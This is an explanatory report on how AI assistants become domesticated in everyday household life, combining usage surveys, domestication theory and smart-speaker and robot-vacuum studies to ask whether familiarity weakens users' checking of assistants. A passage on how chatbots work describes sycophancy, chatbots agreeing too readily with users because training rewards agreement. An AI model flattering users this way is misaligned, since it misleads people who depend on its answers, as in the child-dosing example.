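# How AI Assistants Become Domesticated in Daily Life and What That Does to Human Oversight

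## AI assistants in daily life and the oversight their users provide

An AI assistant is a system that answers requests in ordinary language or carries out tasks for a user. These systems include voice assistants in smart speakers, conversational chatbots such as ChatGPT, and agents, which can also take actions such as sending a message or buying something. People use them at home for recipes, schoolwork, letters, health questions and company. When an assistant makes a mistake at home, the person who asked is usually the only one who can catch it.

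Suppose a parent in their first week of using a chatbot asks it how much paracetamol syrup to give a two-year-old with a fever, and types in the child's age and weight. The parent compares the answer with the leaflet in the box, finds the same dose, and rings a pharmacist to be sure. A year later the child has another fever. By now the parent has asked the chatbot hundreds of questions, most of them about dinner or spelling, and has seldom caught it in an error. This time the parent gives the dose the chatbot states without checking the leaflet or ringing a pharmacist.

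The second answer may be as good as the first. But suppose the bottle in the cupboard belongs to an older sibling. British pharmacies sell children's paracetamol at 120 mg per 5 ml and at 250 mg per 5 ml, so if the answer assumes the weaker syrup and the bottle holds the stronger one, the child gets about twice the intended dose. Checking the label would have revealed the mismatch. Such questions are common. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026) reported that Americans consult chatbots to diagnose themselves and understand lab results, among other reasons, and that nearly all who do so find the information helpful.

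### How many people use assistants, and for what

No single count covers every assistant, but the figures for ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, indicate the scale of use. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reported in August that ChatGPT had more than 1 billion users. By early November it had 1.2 billion weekly users, with 250 million using voice, according to figures from Adam Fry, who leads the consumer product, cited in ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026).

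In February 2026, 49% of US adults used chatbots, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). The figure was 33% in 2024, though Pew worded the question differently that year. Pew's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* (2026) reports that 24% of adults use them every day, which is about half of all users. This includes 12% of adults who use chatbots several times a day and 4% who use them almost constantly.

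Estimates of AI use vary by pollster. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that the share of US adults using AI daily for personal activities rose from 14% in April 2025 to 21% that November, while the share who never used it that way fell from 51% to 38%. Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* reported that the share using AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August, in polling by the research group Epoch AI and the pollster Ipsos. The March figure is much lower than Pew's 24% in February, and different survey questions probably explain much of the gap. Use rose within each series, but figures from different pollsters should not be combined into a trend.

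People who use AI frequently often use it only lightly. Ipsos (2026) asked 1,032 AI users about the day in the previous week when they had used AI most. On that day, 62% had used it for only one or two quick tasks, and 6% had used it repeatedly throughout the day or relied on it heavily.

Most messages sent to ChatGPT from individual accounts are unrelated to work. OpenAI publishes statistics on a monthly sample of 1 million messages from adults, which a language model sorts by topic and purpose without any human reading them. In *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*, Rijo (2026) found from the October release that messages unrelated to work had grown from 48.4% of the total in July 2024 to 67.8% in September 2026. On the free plan, they made up about three-quarters. The main limitation, given in OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), is that the sample excludes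 company accounts and Codex, the firm's coding agent, and so probably understates business use. Heavy users also count for more than light ones because the figures are shares of messages. Personal use also leads when people are counted instead, but by less. Among employed AI users, Ipsos found that 46% had used it mostly for personal things in the past week, 26% mostly for work, and 25% for both about equally.

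The largest topic is what OpenAI labels practical guidance, which covers how-to advice, tutoring, ideas, and health and fitness questions. It accounted for 28.1% of messages in September 2026, ahead of writing at 21.4%, according to *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026), which draws on the same release. Much personal use also has a practical purpose. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) studied browsing records from the home computers of more than 200,000 US households between 2021 and 2024. The records did not show what people typed into ChatGPT, so the study inferred the purpose of each use from the other sites the household visited in the half-hour windows around it. Those sites were mostly for education, job search and looking things up, and less for entertainment. The records stop in 2024 and omit phones,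 where habits may differ.

OpenAI found that outside work, people most often ask for information or clarification, and that requests to produce something are less common. This matters for oversight because an answer to such a question has an effect only when the reader acts on it, believes it or tells someone else, and until then the reader can still check it.

People also use ChatGPT more the longer they have it. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) drew on a 0.1% sample of accounts opened between October 2025 and May 2026. Six months after signing up, users were sending 50% more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The count of tasks tried is cumulative and cannot fall, so the rise in daily messages is better evidence of growing use.

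### How a chatbot produces an answer, and why it can be wrong

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program containing billions of adjustable numbers. Developers set those numbers by training the model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. They then have people or other models score sample answers, and adjust the model towards the kind that scores well. To answer a question, the model uses the conversation so far to compute how probable each possible next word or word fragment is, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. Many chatbots can also search the web or run a calculation, and the results become part of the text the model continues from.

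This procedure makes fluency easier to learn than accuracy. Every page of the training text has examples of grammar and tone, while a particular fact may appear only a few times or in conflicting versions. A model that has not learned a fact can still produce a well-formed sentence with a plausible number in it, an error that researchers call a hallucination. Scoring can make this worse if a lucky guess earns credit and "I don't know" earns none. A wrong dose may therefore be worded as confidently as a right one, so the wording does little to help the parent tell them apart. Mistakes can also come from what the question leaves out. A chatbot that has not been told about the sibling's bottle can do the arithmetic correctly and still give an unsafe answer, unless it asks.

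Chatbots also tend to agree with the user too readily, a fault known as sycophancy. People who score answers often prefer the ones that match what they already think, so training on their scores rewards agreement. A parent who writes "it's 7.5 ml, isn't it?" may get a yes, when a neutral question would have led the chatbot to ask how strong the syrup is.

Models have become far more accurate since 2023, in part because many now look things up and work through a problem before they reply, but they still make mistakes. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) found that 57% of Americans who get news from chatbots say they come across inaccurate information there at least sometimes. Surveys like this are a poor measure of the error rate, because people can report only the inaccuracies they noticed, and some of what they took for errors may have been correct.

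### Oversight, scrutiny, verification, reliance and trust

User oversight is what users do to notice, correct or stop an assistant's mistakes. It is separate from the tests companies run on their models and the rules regulators write. On the first night of fever, it meant reading a leaflet and making a telephone call.

Scrutiny is any effort a user makes to judge whether an output is right or suitable, even just pausing over a number that seems large for a small child. Verification is scrutiny that checks the output against something independent of it, such as a source or a calculation. Reading the leaflet is verification, but asking the chatbot whether it is sure is only scrutiny, because the second answer comes from the same model as the first and may share its error. When an answer includes a link, a user who opens the page and reads the relevant passage has verified the claim, which merely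 being reassured by the link does not do.

Reliance means acting on an assistant's output, a behaviour that others can observe. Trust is the attitude that the assistant will help the user reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain, so researchers have to ask users about it or infer it. They call trust calibrated when it matches how reliable the assistant is at the task.

Users can rely on an AI assistant without trusting it, and they can check its answers without catching its mistakes. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) followed 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore during the spring of 2025, through diaries, interviews and visits to homes and offices. One of them, an American medical student, asked a chatbot for investing advice and noticed only after a long exchange that it had invented a key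 figure. The episode did not make him more cautious, and he relied on the chatbot despite distrusting it: "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place," he told the researchers.

People can also think highly of an assistant and still check its work. A tenant who has happily used a chatbot for months to write letters in a second language might ask a bilingual friend to read her reply to her landlord's lawyer before she sends it. She still thinks highly of the chatbot, but she could lose her flat over a mistake in this letter, and asking the friend takes ten minutes.

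Checking can also fail. A German lawyer whom Beacock and colleagues interviewed used chatbots for translation in her practice. She said they present "wrong results in such a believable way" that she found it hard to tell whether a result was correct. Someone in her position can read every line carefully and still approve a faulty clause. She needs a better way to detect errors, such as a second translator, because reading more carefully may not help.

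These distinctions limit what any one measurement can establish. A survey that finds rising trust does not show that people check less. A log of how often users open the sources behind an answer records one form of verification, but it does not show what else they did to check the answer or whether any of this checking would have caught an error.

### The argument that routine use weakens oversight

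The two nights of fever suggest a general worry that users watch an assistant less as it becomes more ordinary. The argument has five premises.

1. Repeated use makes an assistant a familiar part of daily routine.
2. As it becomes familiar, users check it less.
3. The lost checks would have caught errors that matter.
4. Experience does not restore the checks.
5. Habits formed on answers carry over to actions.

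Therefore, routine use weakens user oversight.

Media scholars developed domestication theory in the 1990s to explain how televisions and computers became a routine part of home life. A similar claim about chatbots, which concerns households more than software, is that a parent can go from treating one as a novelty to using it without deciding to.

The claim about checking is that the same people check less over time because they have grown familiar with the chatbot. A parent who never read the leaflet, even in the first week, is not an example of this, and neither is a population in which the heaviest users happen to be careless. The claim also doesn't cover a parent who checks less because the chatbot has improved or because the questions have become more trivial.

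Checking an AI assistant less often does harm only when the assistant makes an error, the skipped check would have revealed it, and the error has consequences. A parent loses almost nothing by no longer looking up the chatbot's spelling of "broccoli", but may lose the only safeguard against a wrong dose by no longer reading the label on a child's medicine.

The fourth premise is that experience does not lead users to check where assistants fail, either because they seldom find out that an answer was wrong or because finding out does not change what they do. An optimist could reply that people do learn. Someone misled by a chatbot about train times, and then about a tax deadline, may come to see where it fails and check its answers there. They could then check less overall while still making the checks that matter.

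The last premise is that habits formed with chatbots carry over to agents. A parent who has stopped questioning the chatbot's answers might give an agent the password to a pharmacy account and let it reorder the syrup without checking the basket. The parent always has a moment to reconsider a chatbot's answer before pouring the syrup, but an agent may have placed the order before anyone looks. If habits do not carry over, the rest of the argument can still hold, but its conclusion applies only to assistants that give answers and leave the user to act.

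## Domestication: how a household makes a technology its own

The argument's first premise is based on domestication theory, which takes its name from the taming of wild animals. In this theory, people domesticate a technology by fitting it into their spaces, routines and values, which changes both the technology and the people. The publisher of *Domestication of Media and Technology*, a 2006 essay collection, describes a change from "outrageous novelty" to an aspect of everyday life.

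Roger Silverstone, a British media scholar, led the early work. Silverstone, Hirsch and Morley (1992) set out the framework in *Consuming Technologies*, alongside a study of 20 nuclear families in Britain. Researchers spent time in the families' homes, interviewed them and asked them to keep time-use diaries. Leslie Haddon joined Silverstone for the follow-up project. The framework is now much better known than the evidence behind it. According to Haddon (2007) in *Roger Silverstone's legacies*, little of the material on the families reached a wide readership, and many later commentators seem to know only the first case.

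### An alternative to adoption and impact

Silverstone and Haddon (1996), in *Design and the domestication of information and communication technologies*, argued that "design is completed in domestication", and that neither technical change nor individual whim settles what a new device becomes. They thought the common account of new technology, in which people adopt a device and it then changes their lives, left out most of what happens. A manufacturer sells a computer, but a family decides whether to treat it as a tutor or a games machine, and such decisions influence what manufacturers make next.

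Silverstone and Haddon's own example was CD-i, a player for interactive discs that the Dutch company Philips launched in the early 1990s. Philips gave it a remote control instead of a keyboard and made it look like a video recorder so that it would fit in beside a television. Its early market research identified "self-developers" as the likely first buyers, but other people became interested and wanted different software, so Philips had to rethink its strategy. Silverstone and Haddon followed four early buyers, two of whom had passed the machine on or abandoned it within six months. Four cases can only illustrate the point, but they show that domestication can fail.

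The theory was also a reply to talk of an information revolution. Silverstone's *Domesticating the revolution* (1993) questioned the nature, direction and speed of that revolution, and later fieldwork gave these doubts some support. Haddon's *The contribution of domestication research to in-home computing and media consumption* (2006) describes an Irish study in which people's internet use grew out of things they already did. On this view, households change slowly, mostly by adding to what they already have.

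### The four processes, followed through a home computer

Silverstone, Hirsch and Morley named four processes: appropriation, objectification, incorporation and conversion. Suppose a British family buys its first computer in 1990.

Appropriation means bringing a technology into the household. It begins before the purchase, when parents imagine their children writing essays, the children imagine playing games, and someone asks whether the family can afford it. Finding a use can be hard. Haddon (2011), in *Domestication analysis, objects of study, and the centrality of technologies*, drew on his research into 1980s home computers. Buyers could keep household accounts or chart a family tree, but such uses often felt peripheral, and most people played games. Appropriation can also end in refusal. In the 1990s, Haddon and Silverstone studied people aged 60 to 75, some of whom had seen new technology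 reach their workplaces just before they retired and never took it up.

Objectification means giving the technology a place. Parents can see what is on the computer screen if the family puts it in the living room, but not if it goes in a bedroom. A small home can leave the family little choice about where things go. In a study of middle-class Chinese families that Haddon summarises, some parents in small flats left the television off while a child did homework in the same room.

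Incorporation means giving the technology a time in the household's routine. The children might have the computer between homework and supper, and a parent might use it once the children are in bed. The length of each free period can matter as much as the total amount of free time. When a British cable operator wanted to know why so few managers and professionals subscribed, Silverstone and Haddon found that their free time on weekday evenings often came in stretches too short for a film, while every package on sale at the time included films.

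Conversion means showing the technology to outsiders or discussing it with them. The children swap games at school, and a parent mentions the computer at work. Some people who worked from home in the 1990s kept their equipment in view so that visitors would see they had a real job. Worry about what outsiders will think can also keep a technology out of the house. Haddon quotes the reasoning of middle-class households that resisted large televisions and satellite dishes: "They'd think we're the type of people who watch TV all day!"

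These processes overlap, and a household can go through them again. The family's computer might move upstairs when the eldest child starts exams, or be put to new uses when the internet arrives. It might also lose its place altogether, which Norwegian researchers call de-domestication. Many early internet users gave it up. Haddon cites research that found Americans were dropping the internet in 1996 at the same rate as others were taking it up.

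Researchers do not agree on a single list of processes. In 1996, Silverstone and Haddon wrote of commodification, appropriation and conversion. Commodification happens in the marketplace, where advertisers and shops make competing claims about what a device is for. They used appropriation more broadly, to cover both bringing the device home and making it acceptable there. Other versions treat imagining a use as a separate process, and studies of smart speakers have since added externalization, for devices that stay connected to systems outside the home. Definitions also differ. Haddon's 2011 review linked incorporation with space and objectification with time, while Haddon (2016), in *Análisis de la domesticación*, links objectification with space and incorporation with time, as this section does. A claim that a household has "reached the third stage" with its chatbot would therefore mean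 little. Researchers can still ask where people keep a device, when they use it and how they talk about it.

### The moral economy of the household

One family may treat a new computer as an investment in a daughter's exams and require permission for games, while another with the same computer uses it for the whole family's evening entertainment. Silverstone, Hirsch and Morley attribute such differences to the moral economy of the household, the values and rules by which a household gives its own meaning to goods bought on the market.

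The word "economy" is there because a household earns and spends in the market but runs its internal affairs on other principles. An accountant who charges clients by the hour helps her son with his maths for free. Anthropologists had noticed that money changes meaning when it moves between the market and the household, and Silverstone and his colleagues extended the observation to televisions, telephones and computers. They also borrowed the anthropologist Igor Kopytoff's idea that a thing has a biography. Kopytoff's example was a car in Africa. Someone could learn a great deal about the society around it from how the owner raised the money, who borrowed the car and which mechanics repaired it.

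Media are particularly difficult for households because they have what the 1992 chapter calls a double articulation. A television is both an object that a family chooses and looks after, like its furniture, and a channel that brings in the outside world. A family may be happy with the television itself but dislike some of the programmes. It therefore makes rules about who may watch what, how long a teenager may stay on the telephone, or which calls are unwelcome at dinner. Maria Bakardjieva, who studied home internet users in Canada, uses the term micro-regulation for the rules that households make and enforce for themselves. These rules may be explicit, such as a ban on screens after nine, or unspoken.

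Bakardjieva also gave domestication theory the idea of a use genre, a stable way of using a technology that arises from a user's situation rather than the designer's plan. She adapted it from the linguist Valentin Voloshinov, who wrote of "little behaviour genres", meaning styles of talk that suit a typical situation, such as casual conversation in a drawing room. Typical situations among her internet users included being isolated, having moved to a new country, and having relatives scattered across the world. An immigrant who reads newspapers from home every morning and writes to a sister abroad is using the internet in a way that others in the same position would recognise.

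Use genres matter for oversight because makers test an assistant for the uses they have in mind. If people in some common situation settle on another use, their own checks may be the main ones that use gets.

### How manufacturers made radio look at home

Manufacturers can do part of the work of domesticating a technology before it reaches a household. Silverstone and Haddon retell the design historian Adrian Forty's account of the radio, in which manufacturers did much of this work.

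The Burndept Wireless Receiver of 1924 left its wires, valves and controls exposed. Makers and buyers were absorbed in its technical properties, and for most people a radio was the first piece of "modern" technology they had owned. Then technical change slowed, radio became a mass product, and manufacturers could no longer compete by offering a more advanced set, so they competed on appearance instead.

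Appearance mattered more for a radio than for an electric iron, the second most popular electrical device in British homes at the time, because a radio brought another reality into the living room. That could be comforting or disturbing. One solution was to hide the set in a wooden cabinet that matched the furniture. In Forty's words, this helped "to make the monstrous unreality of radio seem part of everyday life". But buyers also wanted a symbol of progress, so the cabinet could not look too ordinary. Gordon Russell's cabinets for the manufacturer Murphy met both demands by looking like modern, slightly futuristic furniture.

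Another manufacturer, Ekco, gave up the disguise altogether. The modernist architects Serge Chermayeff and Wells Coates designed futuristic sets for it in bakelite, an early plastic, and this style gradually became the norm for electronic goods. Forty thought the strategy worked by drawing attention from an uncomfortable present to an appealing future.

Silverstone and Haddon call this kind of design pre-domestication. Designers anticipate a device's place in the home and try to resolve in advance the difficulties it will cause there. The main difficulty is that a device that seems too strange makes people uneasy, while one that seems too familiar gives them no reason to buy it. The wooden cabinet and the bakelite case balanced familiarity and strangeness differently, but both covered the working parts.

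### Beyond the home

A group of Norwegian researchers in Trondheim developed the idea from a different starting point, technology studies. They wanted to know how a technology continues to be shaped once people begin to use it. Merete Lie and Knut Sørensen argued in the 1990s that researchers should look beyond the household. A colleague studied computer hackers, who worked out what their machines were for partly in the places where they met. Sørensen later wrote about the domestication of the car in Norway, which took place across a whole society rather than family by family.

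Domestication research often separates three sides of the process. The practical side is what people do with a technology, the symbolic side is what it means to them, and the cognitive side is what they learn about it. The cognitive side matters for oversight because people might learn where a technology fails as well as how to work it. But they may not, since people can learn enough to get a result without learning how to judge it.

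Others have applied the idea to small firms and introductory internet courses. The theory began with the family television and had to be extended beyond the home to account for the mobile phone, which people carry with them and use mainly to reach others. Chatbots on phones need the same extension. In *Domesticating domestication*, Silverstone (2006) accepted that concepts, including domestication, "take on a life of their own".

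### Adoption, acceptance and habit

Three neighbouring ideas are easy to confuse with domestication, and the evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

Adoption means starting to use a technology. Researchers who study the diffusion of innovations look at who adopts a technology, when, and how its use spreads through a population. Surveys that count chatbot users measure adoption, so they count someone who once asked for a limerick the same as someone who plans every meal with a chatbot.

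Researchers use technology acceptance models to try to predict use from what individuals believe. In the original model, a person who thinks a system is useful and easy to use will intend to use it, and that intention leads to use. Researchers can measure each of these with a questionnaire and test the links statistically, which is an advantage over domestication research, where a single study may take a year of interviews. The model is less helpful for understanding quarrels over the family computer or the neighbours' opinion of a satellite dish. Domestication researchers start from these relationships within the household and with neighbours, and they pay as much attention to people who reject a technology as to those who accept it.

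A habit is an action that a familiar cue sets off with little thought, after enough repetition in the same setting. Someone may click "accept" on every cookie notice by habit, although the notices have no valued place in their life. A family may have domesticated its tax software, with one person in charge of it and a fixed weekend in January set aside, without anyone using it by habit.

The argument's second premise, about checking, depends heavily on something like habit. If people skip the leaflet because asking the chatbot has become automatic, then repetition and cues explain why they don't check it. But a researcher could show that a household keeps its chatbot in the kitchen and regularly uses it in the evening, and still have no evidence that anyone uses it without thinking.

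### How free are users?

Domestication theory gives households a great deal of credit for shaping the technologies they adopt. Silverstone, Hirsch and Morley wrote that when a computer enters the home, "as often as not" the computer changes much more than the household's routines do. That was a reasonable finding around 1990, when a home computer ran whatever its owner loaded onto it and a family could easily turn an educational machine into a games machine.

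The founding texts do recognise limits. Silverstone and Haddon list technical standards, advertising, a device's appearance and its manual among the constraints on how people use it, and say consumers mostly don't see these constraints. They discuss the sociologist Steve Woolgar's study of a computer manufacturer, which found that designing a machine includes "configuring" its user, by defining who that person is and limiting what they are likely to do. They object that Woolgar pictures the user as an individual at a keyboard, with no family or home. The objection is fair, but it doesn't remove the limits Woolgar described.

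Bakardjieva later called for more attention to what technologies do to people's lives, and Haddon conceded in a 2011 review that domestication studies had seldom made this a key question. The theory therefore portrays households as resourceful partly because of what its researchers chose to ask. When they did ask about the longer term, people in several British studies said they could hardly imagine managing without the telephone or, later, email. Haddon compares this dependence to the way people become locked into travelling by car. For example, someone without a mobile phone gets left out when friends use theirs to arrange lunch at an hour's notice.

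This kind of dependence could weaken oversight even if nobody became careless. A household that brings every question to a chatbot may stop keeping a cookbook, a dictionary and a knowledgeable aunt's phone number, which would make the chatbot's answers harder to check. The domestication studies did not test this, but it follows from their finding that people reorganise their lives around the technologies they have.

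Users also have less control over a chatbot than over a bakelite radio. A family can decide to use the chatbot for homework and not for medical questions, but it cannot decide how the company trained the model. The company can also change the model overnight, whereas Ekco could not change a radio it had already sold. Some scholars now write of mutual domestication, in which a system also adapts its users to itself. Domestication theory is still a good guide to where, when and why people use a technology, but it is less reliable on how much they control what the technology does.

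### Familiar in use, unknown inside

People can make a technology familiar without learning how it works. The wooden cabinet made the radio easier to live with by hiding the parts that made it work. Owners of the 1924 set may not have understood the valves either, but they could see them. Once the radio was an ordinary piece of furniture, a listener could know the controls, the schedule and the announcers' voices without knowing how the sound arrived.

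Not knowing how a radio worked hardly mattered, because listeners heard crackling when reception failed. Few parents can explain how a digital thermometer works, but a parent who doubts a reading can take it again with another thermometer. Ignorance of the mechanism becomes a problem for oversight when users also cannot tell that something has gone wrong and have nothing to compare the result with. Users often cannot tell when a chatbot is wrong, because its errors are fluent. Whether they can compare its answers with anything depends on what other sources the household has and whether anyone looks at them.

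Domestication theory does address trust, but a different kind from trust in an answer. Silverstone, Hirsch and Morley argue that domestic routines give people what the sociologist Anthony Giddens calls ontological security, a basic confidence that the world is as it appears to be, which they thought daily life would be impossible without. A parent may draw this security from a kitchen where everything, including the smart speaker's voice, is the same as yesterday, and still have no settled view on whether the speaker gets medical questions right.

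The research tradition also paid little attention to how people judge media content. Its founders came partly from television studies, where some earlier work had examined how the setting affects viewers' interpretation of a programme. In 2005 the media scholar Maren Hartmann complained that domestication researchers had never returned to this question. They had learned where families kept the television and who held the remote control, but much less about whether families believed the news. At least one later study, of children and Disney programmes, did return to the question.

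Two households can both have domesticated a chatbot by every measure in the theory, yet only one may have a routine check on its answers. Both might have used it every day for a year, consulting it at the kitchen table before supper and telling their friends about it. In one, a grandmother who used to be a nurse has made it a rule that nobody gives medicine without reading the box, and the children recite the rule as a family joke. The other household has no such rule. Because the check is part of the first household's routine, it may last as long as the routine does.

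The theory therefore supports the first premise, although some people will give up on an assistant before it becomes familiar. It leaves the second premise open. To test the second, researchers would need records of how often the same people check an assistant's answers to questions of similar importance in their first weeks and again many months later.

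## What studies of smart speakers and household robots found

People had lived with talking and self-moving machines for years before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Researchers interviewed people who used phone assistants, recorded families speaking to smart speakers, and studied homes with robot vacuum cleaners. None of these studies measured how often owners checked the machine's work. But the machines often went wrong, and the interviews and recordings show who noticed and what they did about it.

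A smart speaker is a loudspeaker with microphones and a built-in voice assistant. Amazon released the first, the Echo, in 2014, with an assistant called Alexa that responds when someone says its name. Early assistants recognised a limited range of commands and often lost track of the context when a user asked a follow-up question. Amazon and Google have since rebuilt theirs on large language models, so people can now phrase requests freely and have something close to a conversation. Many of the old complaints about what the assistants could not do are therefore out of date, but how people react when a machine fails has probably changed less.

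### A few failures settled what people would ask

In *Like Having a Really bad PA*, Luger and Sellen (2016) interviewed 14 regular users of phone and tablet assistants, mostly Apple's Siri, between November 2014 and February 2015. All but one had started by playing with the assistant, for example by asking for jokes or trying to trigger comic replies its developers had hidden in it. Play gave them a sense of what the assistant could do, but it also raised their hopes, because a scripted joke is much easier to get right than a real request. One woman said that Siri had "nailed the jokes" but otherwise didn't really understand what she said to it.

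Most people made up their minds after an assistant had failed two to six times at an important task. A magazine editor who worked from home with two small children gave Siri the benefit of the doubt at first, then thought, "no, you're always going to be rubbish", and largely gave up on it. Others kept using their assistant for alarms, reminders and the weather.

Participants were most careful where a mistake would embarrass them. The task they most often refused to hand over was placing a call, and one man imagined Siri ringing someone he had not spoken to for seven or eight years. For complex tasks, they all checked the screen for confirmation. This was easy to do because someone who dictates a message to her sister, for example, knows what she meant to say and can compare it with the words on the screen.

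These users learned from experience, which counts against the argument's fourth premise, that experience does not restore checks. But they gained only a rough sense of the assistant's abilities. Half said they did not know what it could do, and someone who had stopped asking Siri for directions was unlikely to discover that a later update had fixed the problem. People with less technical knowledge also tended to blame failures on their own wording, so they may have learned little about where the assistant is weak. The sample was also small and included only people who called themselves regular users, so it left out people who had tried Siri and given up on it.

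### Failure at the dinner table

*Voice Interfaces in Everyday Life* (Porcheron, Fischer and colleagues, 2018) used recordings instead of interviews, which depend on what people remember. The researchers gave each of five households an Echo for a month and placed a recorder beside it. Each recorder kept only the last minute of sound. When it detected the word "Alexa", it saved that minute and at least the next one. The recorders collected over six hours of talk, including more than 880 requests to the Echo.

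The published extracts come from one family, whom the researchers call the Kents, at dinner on Mother's Day, when they had owned the Echo for about a week. Susan, the mother, asks it for a game in which players name a song from its opening seconds, while she and her husband are telling their son to finish his food. The Echo doesn't respond. Her husband tries, and after five seconds of silence their daughter remarks that "she" didn't like that. The daughter then tries, and the Echo offers a radio station with a garbled name.

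Later they ask the Echo to "set" a family quiz, and three times it replies that it cannot answer or understand their question. They reword the request each time but keep the word "set", which was probably the problem. Finally the father says "enable" instead, and the Echo finds a quiz.

The family catch these errors without effort because they know what they asked for and can hear that they haven't got it. Four people at the table are listening, so when one person's wording fails, another can suggest a change. Working out the cause is much harder, and Porcheron and colleagues found that the Echo's replies gave little help. The Kents had given an instruction, but the Echo replied as if they had asked a question.

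Where a household keeps an assistant affects this kind of shared oversight. Four of the five households put the Echo in a kitchen or dining area, where everyone in the room could hear the answers. A chatbot on a phone usually answers one person, so nobody else at the table knows if an answer needs correcting.

Failures also led users to change how they spoke. Hector (2025), in *Joint journeys*, analysed video and audio recordings from German households and found that people adapted their language to the speaker's constraints, while personalisation features fitted the speaker to its users. Luger and Sellen's interviewees had dropped words, slowed down and even changed their accents. A speaker can therefore seem to become more reliable because its owner has learned how to talk to it. A family that has learned to say "enable" will get fewer failures from the same software, and may trust it with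 more as a result.

Users had no settled view of what they were talking to. *Human and Non-Human Agency as Practical Accomplishment* (Habscheid, Hector and Hrncal, 2023) argues that a smart speaker has no fixed status as an agent, and that users treat it as one at some moments and not at others. Nine current and former owners interviewed in Germany in 2021 called the assistant by its name, and some lost their temper with it. But they used it mainly to play music and thought it too stupid to be a companion, and two had stopped using theirs.

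These German owners often turned to a screen for purchases or for news they cared about, because they wanted to see the product or choose the source themselves. Their low opinion of the assistant protected them because it led them to give it few important tasks.

### What owners used smart speakers for

Brause and Blank (2020), in *Externalized Domestication*, applied domestication theory to smart speakers, which 24% of US households owned by 2018. That summer they interviewed 12 owners, recruited mainly through online groups for smart speaker users. Seven described themselves as good with technology. Earlier research had found that people used voice assistants for convenience and entertainment. Brause and Blank identified six more kinds of use: companionship, self-control and productivity, help with sleep, health care, peace of mind, and making a home more accessible.

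Many of these uses were modest. A woman who lived alone talked to her speaker to hear a voice in the house. Another set a five-minute timer when she needed to concentrate, and said the speaker "keeps me in check". A man whose light switch was on the far side of the room told Alexa to turn on the lights as he came through the door.

One interviewee, whom the study calls Peter, used Alexa for tasks with higher stakes. He wrote a small Echo program called Pill Manager. When he was ill, he told Alexa what time he had taken a pill, and if he forgot, he could ask it the next day. He also put an Echo in the home of a friend aged about 89 who often fell, so she could call him for help by voice.

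A fault in either arrangement could go unnoticed until it mattered. If Alexa heard "nine" as "five", Peter would not catch the error, because he was asking for a time he did not remember. If his friend's internet connection failed, she might not find out until she had fallen and needed help. Brause and Blank report no such accident, but their interviewees did complain of unreliable devices and unstable connections.

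The friend's Echo is also an example of externalization, a process that Brause and Blank propose adding to domestication theory and define as the impact of networked devices on each other's domestication. A smart speaker can control lights, heating and locks, and connect to a speaker in another house, so a decision about one device alters how people use the others. One owner had meant to buy one or two speakers but bought more because he wanted the sound to follow him from room to room.

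Another interviewee, Adam, had ended every day for about a year with the command "good night house", which turned off lights, amplifiers and anything streaming from the internet, and switched on the lights upstairs. He said the purpose was "to make sure we haven't left anything on". His household had given the system much of the job of checking the house before bed. If the system missed something, he would probably notice a lamp still on in the hall, but an amplifier in an empty room could stay on all night. Brause and Blank do not report whether anyone still went round to look. If nobody did, routine use had removed a check on the house itself, even though nobody had become careless about the assistant.

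### Robot vacuum cleaners and their owners

A robot vacuum cleaner is a simple forerunner of AI agents because it acts without supervision, though it cannot answer questions. The American company iRobot launched the best-known one, the Roomba, in 2002. Early Roombas moved partly at random to cover the whole floor.

An ethnography by Jodi Forlizzi and Carl DiSalvo found that families who got a Roomba rearranged their homes and changed how they cleaned. They also gave the robot a name and a personality. Forlizzi also gave six families either a robot vacuum or a stick vacuum, according to Experientia's *Ethnographic study of robotic products in the home*. Families with the robot cleaned more often, and more of their members took part, while those with the stick vacuum did not change their cleaning significantly.

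Sung, Guo and colleagues (2007), in *My Roomba Is Rambo*, wanted to know whether people who had acquired a Roomba outside a study also grew attached to it. They questioned 30 enthusiasts from an owners' forum by telephone or email. Eighteen felt that their Roomba had intentions, feelings and unique characteristics. Three listed it, with its name and age, as a member of their household. One man called one of his Roombas "crazy", because it bumped into things, and another "refined", although he knew that they had the same or similar software.

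The Roomba did not save these owners time or labour. Cleaning took longer than with an ordinary vacuum cleaner, and someone had to free the robot when it got stuck under a chair. Most owners spent about 15 minutes cleaning its brushes, bin and motors after most runs, the only new chore they complained about. They said they worried about it and felt sorry for it when it got stuck. They also changed their habits to suit it. In one family, the children began putting their toys away before bed because the Roomba would be cleaning early the next morning.

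These owners were fond of their robots and kept watching them, partly because they enjoyed seeing whether the robots would avoid obstacles. They noticed the robots' failures but excused them. This is a problem for the argument's second premise, that people check a machine less as it becomes familiar.

The evidence comes from fans, however, and people who had stopped using their Roomba after a month were unlikely to be posting on the forum. Participants had owned their robots for between a week and five years, but Sung and colleagues did not follow them over time to see whether they watched less. Even owners who watched could overlook a missed patch under the bed, and those who judge the robot by the floor they can see may think it more thorough than it is.

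### How owners came to accept a listening device

A smart speaker has to listen for its name, so its microphones stay on unless someone mutes them. When it detects the name, it sends the request to the company's computers for processing. People in the room can hear when a command fails, but they can't tell from the speaker's behavior whether the company has stored a recording or used it in a way the owner would object to.

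The German owners interviewed in 2021 dealt with privacy risks in several ways. Some suspected that the speaker recorded everything they said and that the company might sell the data. Some of these owners kept a speaker in the living room but not in the bedroom. Others said that they had nothing to hide, or that companies would collect their data whatever they did. One man explained that he wanted to believe nobody was listening in, so he did, which spared him the tiring effort of constantly suspecting a device in his own home. Another owner stopped using his speaker because of privacy concerns.

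Owning a speaker for longer does not help people judge this risk. After three trouble-free years, an owner knows how well the speaker hears over a boiling kettle, but may know no more about what happens to the recordings than on the first day. Any terms the owner read at the start may also be out of date. *The Domestication of Voice-Activated Technology & Eavesmining* (Neville, 2019) used archived web pages to trace the Echo's conditions of use from its release until early 2019. It concluded that they had permitted more and more surveillance, with little to alert users to the changes.

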